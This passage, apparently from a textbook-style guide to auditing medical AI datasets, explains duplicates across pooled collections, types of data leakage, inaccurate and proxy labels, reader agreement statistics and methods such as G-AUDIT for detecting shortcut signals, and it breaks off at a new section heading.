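Developers who want more data often combine public datasets, many of which contain parts of one another. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and searched them for duplicates. They reduced each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points and recorded whether each point was brighter or darker than the scan's median, which gave a code of 4,096 ones and zeros. They counted two scans as duplicates if their codes differed in at most 100 places.

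With this method, some adjustments for particular datasets and much manual tracing, they found 118,487 duplicate pairs. Removing the surplus copies shrank the collection by only 7.2%, but the copies were spread widely. When they counted the 782 datasets from one repository as one, they found overlaps in 136 of the resulting 253 datasets.

Overlap on this scale undermines external validation, which means testing a model on patients from another place or time. FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas, for example, both include scans from a third collection, AutoPET. A team that trained a model on one and tested it on the other would appear to have an independent test, but some of the test scans would also be in the training data. Cross-validation within a pooled collection has the same weakness. Kirchhoff and colleagues did not measure how much the overlap had raised any published score, and the mouth-screening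 audit shows that the effect can be small.

Removing duplicates after pooling catches only some of them. Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs by eye. Of the 1,000 that their code had flagged, 989 were real duplicates. Of the 4,000 it had not flagged, each a scan and its closest match, 974 were duplicates too. Many were different reconstructions of one scan, or images from different moments of the same examination. They conclude that collections need a written record of which datasets they contain and where those came from, because comparing images cannot replace one.

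### The types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists eight types of leakage, including duplicates and shared patients. The clinical examples here are illustrations.

| Type | Clinical example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Developers score a sepsis model on the patients it was trained on |
| Preparing the data before the split | They fill blank albumin values with the average of all patients, including test patients |
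| Choosing inputs before the split | They pick the 20 genes that best separate all patients by outcome, then split |
| Duplicates across the split | One X-ray is in both sets under two file names |
| Inputs the model should not have | A model of pneumonia risk receives the antibiotic given for pneumonia |
| Training on the future | A model learns from 2024 admissions and is tested on those from 2021 |
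| Related records across the split | Two scans of one patient fall on opposite sides |
| A test set unlike the intended patients | Developers test a skin cancer model only on clear-cut cases |

Choosing inputs before splitting the patients into training and test sets can produce a good test score even when none of the inputs predict the outcome. With 20,000 genes and 50 patients, some genes will match the outcome by chance across all 50. If developers pick those genes and then split the patients, the chance match is present in both sets, so the model also scores well on the held-out patients. Developers should split first and choose the genes using only the training patients.

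*Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a review of diabetes models, found a data preparation error in one of its eight main studies. The developers had used SMOTE, which creates artificial patients with a rare outcome by blending the data of similar real ones, before splitting the data into training and test sets. Some of the artificial patients in the training set could therefore be partial copies of real patients in the test set.

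A dataset audit can find duplicates, related records and illegitimate inputs, because they are present in the data. Developers can still introduce leakage later, even with a flawless dataset, if they score a model on patients it was trained on, or prepare the data and choose inputs before setting the test set aside. The people who release a dataset can reduce that risk by publishing a fixed split by patient, with the test set in a separate file.

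### Inputs that contain the outcome

The highest scores often come from inputs that reveal the outcome. *AI/ML Model Updating for Patient Safety in Healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death in intensive care. If it receives all the data from a patient's stay, it learns that staff switch off the ventilator when a patient dies, so it scores almost perfectly but is useless to a doctor. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* lists the similar practice of using blood tests taken after the outcome.

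A milder form of the problem is common in research on chronic kidney disease. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of AI models. To count as prediction, a study needed a starting time, inputs available by that time, and a later kidney outcome. Only 46 studies met this standard. In another 122, the models recognised disease already present when patients gave their blood and urine samples, and one study was unclear.

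Doctors diagnose the disease mainly from creatinine in the blood, which they use to estimate how well the kidneys filter, and from albumin in the urine. A model that receives those measurements from the same visit as the diagnosis can largely reconstruct the doctor's rule. Several of the studies reported accuracies at or near 100%. Studies that predicted later kidney failure or dialysis generally scored lower, but their results were more useful.

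Not all of the 122 studies have leakage. Some tried to recognise existing kidney disease from a photograph of the retina, which could help find patients who have never had a blood test. Whether an input is legitimate depends on what staff will know when they use the model. Creatinine is a fair input for predicting dialysis in five years, but a poor one for predicting a diagnosis based on the same result.

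An auditor therefore has to fix the moment of prediction and check whether each input value was available by then. This requires knowing both when the event happened and when the result reached the record. A blood sample drawn at four in the morning may have no result until six. The pneumonia code of the invented 71-year-old patient describes her condition on arrival, but a coder entered it after she had gone home, so a model that runs at admission can't use it. Many published studies don't give readers enough information to check this. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, found that the studies described the timing of their inputs inconsistently.

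Testing how well each input predicts the outcome on its own helps an auditor decide where to look first for leakage. Suppose a hospital wants to predict, 24 hours after admission, which patients will die during their stay, and its dataset has a column for comfort care, which doctors order when they stop trying to cure a patient. By the end of their stay, 70% of the patients who died had such an order, compared with 2% of the survivors. That column alone gives an AUC of 0.84. If the auditor counts only orders entered within the first 24 hours, the figures are 10% and 1%, and the AUC falls to about 0.55. Most of the column's predictive value came from decisions that doctors had not yet made at the time of the prediction. An input that leaks only a little would not stand out this way, so the auditor still has to check when the values of every other input were recorded.

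## Labels that are wrong or measure the wrong thing

A held-out test also can't reveal faults in the labels themselves, because it scores the model against the same kind of label.

A label can be wrong, as when a patient with healthy lungs is recorded as having pneumonia. Experts can also disagree about what the label should be. And a label can be accurate but measure something other than what the user wants, as when a hospital uses the size of a patient's bills to judge how ill the patient is. The deaths in the Pittsburgh pneumonia data were this last kind of label.

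### Re-reading public chest X-rays

The labels in most large public X-ray collections come from software that searches radiologists' written reports. ChestX-ray14, which the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017, has 112,120 images labelled this way. According to its documentation, the labels were expected to be more than 90% accurate.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked 50 images for each label. He first accepted any label that the image could plausibly support, then applied a stricter rule closer to normal practice. The dataset's team had tested its software on a different collection, and the last column gives the team's figures where they exist.

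| Label | Correct, lenient rule | Correct, stricter rule | Dataset team's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Fibrosis | 46% | 26% | none |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

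The emphysema result occurred because the software matched the word "emphysema" without distinguishing the lung disease from subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The label should mean the lung disease, but 86% of the images showed subcutaneous emphysema.

The other errors are harder to explain. Oakden-Rayner points out that radiologists leave out findings the referring doctor already knows about, and that some reports say only that nothing has changed. These omissions explain missing labels, but he was checking labels that marked a finding as present. Some of those labels may have been right about the patient, because the original radiologist could have known about a fever, or seen detail that was lost when the dataset's team shrank the images. He argues that a label is still a poor one for a model that receives only the image if nothing visible in the image supports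 it.

Later collections have similar problems. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each of two widely used datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 images per label. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the label.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
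| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lung | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All images | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

The labelling software seems to be the main cause of the wrong labels. At least one radiologist disputed the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and for 64 of them the original written report supported the radiologist. One MIMIC-CXR report read "no definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the software labelled the image as pneumonia.

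These percentages are rough. With 20 images per label, a figure of 40% has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The two radiologists also disagreed about whether the label was correct for about a fifth of the images, so some of the apparent error reflects differences between readers.

### Measuring disagreement with Cohen's kappa

Counting how often two readers agree can be misleading, because two people who both answer "no" most of the time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

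κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two radiologists look for pneumonia on 100 X-rays:

| | Second radiologist: yes | Second radiologist: no |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist: yes | 10 | 10 |
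| First radiologist: no | 10 | 70 |

Two readers each answer "yes" or "no" for the same 100 images and agree on 80, so their observed agreement (p_o) is 0.80. Each answers "yes" 20% of the time, so by chance they would both answer "yes" on 4% of images and "no" on 64%, which makes their expected agreement (p_e) 0.68. Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e), which is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. That is much less impressive than 80% agreement.

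In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists read 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports or the patients' histories. They could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each finding. Their agreement, measured with a weighted kappa that penalises "yes" versus "no" more than disagreements involving "uncertain", was 0.67 for fluid around the lung but only 0.15 for collapsed lung tissue.

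The same two radiologists separately labelled the written reports, with kappas between 0.80 and 0.94. Their agreement about what a report means doesn't show that the report matches what others see in the image. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, the two had a kappa of 0.94 with each other on the reports, but the report labels had a kappa of only about 0.22 with the final image labels.

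Labels made from the images often disagreed with labels made from the reports, and neither set can be treated as simply correct. Across 12 findings, 59% of those marked present from the images were marked absent from the reports, and 40% of those marked present from the reports were marked absent from the images. The senior radiologist who settled disputes between the image readers attributed many of the mismatches to missing clinical history, which doctors often use to decide whether a pale patch is infection, fluid or blood.

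### The best score a test can show

Disagreement between radiologists limits the performance that a model can be shown to have. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients in the example really have pneumonia. Each radiologist misses five of them and wrongly diagnoses five healthy patients, and the two never make the same mistake. These numbers produce exactly the table above.

If the second radiologist's answers are the test labels, even a flawless model, which gives all 20 ill patients a high risk and everyone else a low one, has an AUC of 0.84. Its correct predictions count as errors wherever the radiologist was wrong. A model that copies the first radiologist exactly has an AUC of 0.69, though it is as good as the second radiologist.

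If the mistakes follow no pattern, no model can reliably beat 0.84. A score of 0.95 on these labels would therefore be a bad sign, because it would suggest that the radiologist's mistakes follow a pattern and that the model has learned it.

The choice of labels can also change which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues scored the same models against both sets of labels. For consolidation, the average AUC was 0.77 with image labels and 0.71 with report labels. For collapsed lung tissue, they used each set of labels to rank a group of models that had learned from images and text together and were then trained further on labelled X-rays. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

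Adding readers helps correct careless mistakes. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes a test set in which five radiologists labelled every image and the majority label was used. But a majority vote doesn't correct for a labelling habit that most of the readers share. In *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019), two radiologists re-read 565 images, partly to find the cases on which readers agreed. Scoring a model only on those cases avoids disputed labels but leaves out many of the hardest patients. If a dataset includes every reader's answer, users can calculate the score with and without the disputed cases.

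### When cost stands for illness

Many US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. More readers would not have helped in this case. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the actual health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

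The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

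The reason is that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, with a difference of $1,801 per year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive Black patients. They also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

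To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of held-out patients each model rated highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
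| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models look reasonable by ordinary measures of accuracy, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

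Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label. It counts only diagnosed conditions, so it probably understates illness in people who see doctors less often. The sickest patients also aren't necessarily the ones extra care would help most, though Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume they are.

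The bills were accurate, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. An auditor needs to compare the label with a second measure of what it is supposed to represent, across groups of patients. The $1,801 gap was calculated from costs and diagnoses alone, so an auditor could have found it before anyone trained a model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

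### How to audit labels

A label audit starts with a written definition of each label. At least two qualified readers then judge a random sample of records without seeing the existing labels or each other's answers, and another expert resolves any disagreements. If a label is defined by what is visible in an image, the readers need only that image, but they may need blood tests and later notes to judge a diagnosis.

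Hiding the existing label matters because seeing it can sway a reviewer's judgment. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), three radiologists checked each X-ray without seeing one another's answers or the original report. But they saw labels that a language model had extracted from the report, and chose whether to agree fully, agree mostly or disagree. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but it may make the labels seem more accurate than they are. The radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's study also saw the labels they were judging, so a blinded reading might have found even more errors.

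The sample has to include records labelled normal. Oakden-Rayner also reviewed MURA, a set of arm X-rays that radiologists had labelled normal or abnormal as they read them. The MURA paper reported worn joints in 35 of the 100 abnormal studies examined, which suggested that the labels covered joint disease. Oakden-Rayner re-read 714 X-rays without seeing the labels and found that only 60% of those with joint disease were labelled abnormal. Many radiologists had apparently taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

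The size of the random sample depends on how precise the estimate of the error rate needs to be:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The number of records an auditor needs to check depends on the expected label error rate and the acceptable margin of error. At 95% confidence, an auditor who expects 10% of labels to be wrong and wants a margin of 3 percentage points needs a random sample of 385 records. The size of the dataset hardly affects this number unless the dataset is small. If 300 random records contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

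A random sample gives little information about rare labels. Fewer than 0.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14 have the hernia label, so a sample of 385 would contain one or two such images. The auditor therefore also needs a targeted sample, with perhaps 50 or 100 records for each rare label and for each hospital or labelling method that might be a source of errors. With 50 records, the margin of error is still up to 14 percentage points.

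Error rates from a targeted sample need to be weighted by how common each label is to give an overall rate. Suppose 90% of a dataset is labelled "normal" and 5% of those labels are wrong, while the other 10% is labelled "pneumonia" and half of those labels are wrong. A sample with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 27.5%, but the rate in the whole dataset is 9.5%. For the same reason, the totals of 49% to 59% in Rafferty and Rajan's study don't estimate the share of labels that are right across either dataset.

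### Using a model to find suspect labels

Experts can't re-read 100,000 images, but a model can help them choose which ones to read. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that works in four steps:

1. Use cross-validation to get predicted probabilities for every record from a model that did not train on that record.
2. For each label, average the probability that the model gives it across all records that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
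3. Flag a record if the model's probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels reach their thresholds, take the one with the highest probability.
4. Rank the flagged records by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the most likely alternative.

Separate thresholds help when one label is rare. Suppose the model gives pneumonia an average probability of 0.40 on images labelled pneumonia, and normal an average of 0.95 on images labelled normal. An image labelled normal gets 0.45 for pneumonia and 0.55 for normal. The method flags it because 0.45 is above the average for pneumonia and 0.55 is below the average for normal. Choosing the more likely label would not flag it.

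Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the label errors exactly under certain conditions, even when the model's probabilities are somewhat off. One condition is that each label is more common among records that truly belong to that class than among records of any other class. Another is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the record's true class. A clerk who picks wrong codes at random might come close to meeting this second condition, but software that misreads a particular phrase doesn't meet it, because its mistakes depend on the record's wording.

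The method could fail badly on the emphysema labels. Because 86% of them are on images of air under the skin, a model trained on them would probably learn to label that finding as emphysema. It would then give those images a high probability of emphysema, so the method would not flag them. The method could instead flag the correct labels as errors, because the few images of real lung emphysema would differ from most of the images labeled emphysema. It would also miss the problem with cost labels, since the recorded costs are accurate and the model is trained to predict them.

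A flagged record may also be correctly labelled but unusual or difficult. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, did not match the ones people recognised. Northcutt and colleagues remove flagged records automatically before training, which is risky with clinical data because it could delete patients with rare forms of a disease. It is safer to give the flagged records to the blinded readers as another targeted sample, mixed with unflagged records so that the readers can't tell which labels are suspect.

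## Shortcuts and how to measure their risk before training

Even when the labels are right, a model can predict them using a shortcut, a signal with no medical connection to them, such as the mark that the portable machine stamped on X-rays in the invented example. A signal can act as a shortcut only if it predicts the label and a model can recover it from the input. If the portable machine left no trace in its images, its use would still predict pneumonia, but a model that receives only images couldn't exploit that. If the mark appeared on equal shares of ill and healthy patients' X-rays, a model could easily recover it, but relying on it wouldn't improve the predictions. An auditor can check both conditions before anyone trains a diagnostic model.

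### Hospitals and scanners that predict disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection whose labels Oakden-Rayner examined. The pneumonia label appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. As a result, 91% of the images labelled pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without that label. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

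A neural network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same pool. It scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH collection, so much of the pooled score came from telling the two hospitals apart. On images from a third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. That figure is rough because the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia images, but it is no worse than the score within Mount Sinai. The drop from 0.931 therefore reflects an inflated pooled score rather than a collapse in Indiana.

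Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of held-out images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

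Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

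In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their image model had an AUC of 0.78. A model given only facts about hospital routine, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, had an AUC of 0.89.

To find out what the image model relied on, they tested it on groups of patients with and without fractures who were increasingly alike:

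| How the test patients were matched | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Not matched | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital routine | 0.52 |

Some of this drop is medically reasonable, since older and thinner people break their hips more often. But once the scanner, the department and the other routine facts no longer differed between the groups, the model did no better than guessing. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's hip fracture model, which scored 0.99 with and without matching. They had fewer variables to match on, but the result suggests a model can learn to detect the fractures themselves.

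COVID-19 datasets were prone to shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models which seemed accurate relied on confounding factors rather than signs of the disease, and failed at new hospitals. They attributed this to how teams had collected the images. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used a dataset with 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays of patients who had pneumonia before COVID-19 emerged. Any difference in equipment or image processing between the two periods would predict the label.

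Testing at another hospital may not expose a shortcut either, as DeGrave and colleagues warn. For example, many hospitals use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on such a common practice could score well almost everywhere and still be of little use to a doctor.

### Beans, beer and race

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models on a task that should be impossible, which was to tell from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoids refried beans or beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites, as Witherspoon (2025), in *Beer, beans, and medicine*, reports. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. (ZME Science gives these figures as accuracies of 63% and 73%, which is a mistake.)

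The X-rays contained information that could be related to diet, even though knees don't show what people eat. According to ZME Science, models could identify the clinical site from an X-ray with 98.2% accuracy and the patient's sex with 98.7%. If men drink more beer than women, or people near one site drink more than people near another, a model can use sex or site to predict beer drinking better than chance. Hill and colleagues tried to remove such clues, but Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as only marginally successful because the models learned other patterns instead.

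Models can detect some signals that people can't see. Radiologists can't tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that models can, and that the models also worked on datasets from elsewhere. Obvious explanations such as body mass index and breast density didn't account for this. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while models using X-rays of people with similar body mass index scored between 0.92 and 0.99. Models using mammograms scored 0.81, compared with 0.54 for breast density alone and 0.61 for density and age together.

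Some take this to mean that any diagnostic model might treat patients differently by race, and that no doctor looking at the images could notice. Others object that a model that can identify race when trained to do so does not necessarily use it when trained to find pneumonia. Hill and colleagues give the same caution about their own experiments. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes them as saying that success at spotting a variable "merely establishes potential".

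The objection is valid, but it doesn't rule out the risk. Race can help a model predict a label that is more common in one group, whether the difference comes from real illness, unequal access to care or a biased label such as cost. If race and the label are unrelated in the dataset, using race wouldn't improve the model's predictions on average. An experiment that measures only how well a model predicts race can't distinguish these cases.

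### Utility: how much an attribute tells about the label

G-AUDIT, a method that Drenkow and colleagues developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, measures both conditions for every attribute recorded in a dataset. Utility is how much information the attribute provides about the label, and detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. An attribute that is high on both is a candidate shortcut.

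Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain someone is about it before learning anything else. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute. For a yes-or-no label that is "yes" for a share p of the records, entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

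It is 1 bit when p is one half, as with a fair coin, and 0 when every record has the same label.

A hypothetical dataset contains 500 skin photographs from each of two clinics. At the first clinic 200 of the lesions are malignant, and at the second 50 are.

| | Malignant | Share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clinics together | 250 of 1,000 | 25% | 0.811 bits |
| First clinic | 200 of 500 | 40% | 0.971 bits |
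| Second clinic | 50 of 500 | 10% | 0.469 bits |

The clinics are the same size, so the uncertainty left after learning the clinic is the average of 0.971 and 0.469, or 0.720 bits. The utility of "clinic" is 0.811 − 0.720, or about 0.09 bits.

Even a shortcut with a utility this low can matter. The first clinic supplied 80% of the malignant images and 40% of the benign ones, so a model that ranked patients by clinic alone would have an AUC of 0.70. For comparison, the stamped mark has a utility of 0.53 bits.

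Drenkow and colleagues rescale utility from raw bits so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. They also correct for the number of categories. Without that correction, an attribute with many values would look informative by chance. For example, a patient number, which is unique to each patient, would "predict" the label perfectly.

### Detectability: how well a model can recover the attribute

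To measure detectability, the auditor trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the input, for example the clinic from the photograph. Cross-validation gives each record a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and these predictions, rescaled in the same way. As in any other split, all of a patient's images should stay in the same fold.

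The label can distort this measurement. In the example, even if the two clinics took photographs in the same way, a model that recognised malignancy could still guess the clinic. If it answered "first clinic" for every malignant lesion and "second clinic" for every benign one, it would be right for 650 of the 1,000 images. The clinic would appear detectable even though it had no effect of its own on the images.

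When the disease affects the input, the remedy is to condition on the label. The auditor trains one model on only the malignant images and another on only the benign images, so that recognising malignancy no longer helps either model.

This correction is incomplete. With identical photographs, the malignant-only model would do best by always predicting "first clinic", where 80% of its images came from, and the benign-only model by always predicting "second clinic". Drenkow and colleagues pool the predictions from all the models before calculating detectability, which could bring back the same 650 correct predictions. Weighting the clinics equally during training reduces the problem, and they used this kind of weighting for clinical notes. Calculating detectability within each label group and then averaging would avoid it.

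Conditioning on the label is wrong when the input influences the label, as when injuries and illness lead to death. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have severe wounds and half have severe disease, and the two are unrelated, so 250 patients have both and 250 have neither. If only the 750 patients with at least one of them die, all of the dead without wounds had the disease, compared with half of the dead with wounds. Wounds and disease are therefore linked among the dead, even though they are unrelated among all 1,000 patients. For data like these, Drenkow and colleagues train one model on everyone.

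An auditor who isn't sure which way the influence runs can calculate detectability both ways. For clinical notes, the two results differed only slightly.

### Putting a bound on the loss

Neither measure estimates how badly a model could fail. Drenkow and colleagues add an optional experiment to do this, using an artificial marker that any model can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table.

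1. Put the marker on every record with a positive label and on none of the others. Its utility is then 1.
2. Lower the utility by reversing the marker on a random share of the records, and train a diagnostic model on the result. Repeat with different shares.
3. Test each model on data where the marker is related to the label as it was in training.
4. Test it again on data where the relationship is completely reversed, so that every negative record has the marker and no positive record does.
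5. Take the difference between the two AUCs as the approximate worst-case loss for an attribute with that utility.

The reversed test is severe. For example, if all the healthy patients at a hospital had the stamped mark and none of the ill ones did, the AUC of the model that ranks marked images first would fall from 0.94 to 0.

The estimated loss in AUC was about 0.2 for the highest-risk attributes in the skin and intensive-care datasets, enough to lower an AUC of 0.85 to 0.65. Most real losses from a single attribute should be smaller, because few attributes are perfectly detectable and few hospitals would reverse the relationship completely. But the experiment tests one marker at a time, so a model that relied on several unrelated shortcuts could lose more.

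### Skin photographs, clinical notes and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues ran G-AUDIT on the training images of ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. They used malignant or benign as the label and left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
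| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. Height and width are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions before the test, so a model couldn't get the original size from the dimensions. Some other trace of it must have survived, perhaps in the sharpness or the framing.

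Skin colour is moderately detectable, but it had no measurable utility in this dataset, so it is an unlikely shortcut here. A model could still work better on some skin colours than on others. G-AUDIT measures whether an attribute predicts the label, and a dataset with very few photographs of dark skin could score zero on that and still produce a model that fails on dark skin.

The clinical notes came from Johns Hopkins, and the task was to judge whether a phrase stigmatised a patient. This depends on context, since "claims" can imply doubt in "the patient claims" but not in "insurance claims". The 5,201 short passages fell into three groups, covering patients' credibility, their compliance with advice, and their appearance or demeanour. In the compliance and appearance groups, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex.

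Specialty was related to sex and race, though. All the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on signs of the specialty could therefore treat groups of patients differently without using race or sex directly. An auditor who examined only demographic attributes would probably miss how this happened.

Drenkow and colleagues used 34,386 intensive care records from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, to predict death from measurements and treatments in the first 24 hours. A large share of the most detectable attributes were missing values. For example, a missing temperature appeared in the table as a negative number, which any model can detect. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable. These attributes reflect the care patients received, as Agniel and colleagues found for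 the timing of blood tests.

Drenkow and colleagues also used the intensive-care data to check detectability against an older method, which freezes a trained diagnostic model and tests how well its internal values predict each attribute. They measured detectability with six kinds of model, and its rank correlations with the older method's scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.92. A test made before training therefore gives a good indication of which attributes a trained model will encode, though a model can encode an attribute without relying on it.

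### What the ranking leaves to people

Ventilator use is a fair input for comparing a hospital's death rate with those of other hospitals, but not for deciding who needs a ventilator. G-AUDIT gives it the same utility and detectability in both cases. Age is similarly ambiguous in the skin data, since older people do get more skin cancer. Drenkow and colleagues accept that someone with clinical knowledge still has to decide which high-ranking attributes are legitimate.

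A more serious limit is that G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would automatically find shortcuts that researchers had previously discovered by eye, such as chest drains or watermarks on X-rays, but it could do so only if the dataset had a column for them. At Mount Sinai, nobody had recorded that the emergency department's images had reversed colours. The audit would have flagged a problem if the dataset had a column for the department, but not otherwise.

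Auditors can add attributes of their own that are easy to compute, such as file size, compression settings, image dimensions and average brightness. The classifier that Vangala and colleagues built from file properties shows how much these can reveal. Auditors can also look through a few hundred images from each hospital and each label and note any differences.

G-AUDIT also examines attributes one at a time, so it can miss a combination that predicts the label. Suppose two clinics each have two cameras. The first clinic uses camera A mostly for malignant lesions and camera B mostly for benign ones, and the second clinic does the reverse. Across the whole dataset, the clinic alone and the camera alone might not predict the label, but together they predict it well. Adding "clinic and camera" as a single attribute would expose this, but someone would have to think of adding it.

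Low detectability is weaker evidence than high detectability, because a more powerful model might detect what the auditor's model missed. Drenkow and colleagues recommend using several models of different complexity. They also warn against fixed cut-offs, since detectability isn't easy to compare between datasets.

### Predicting the label without the patient's data

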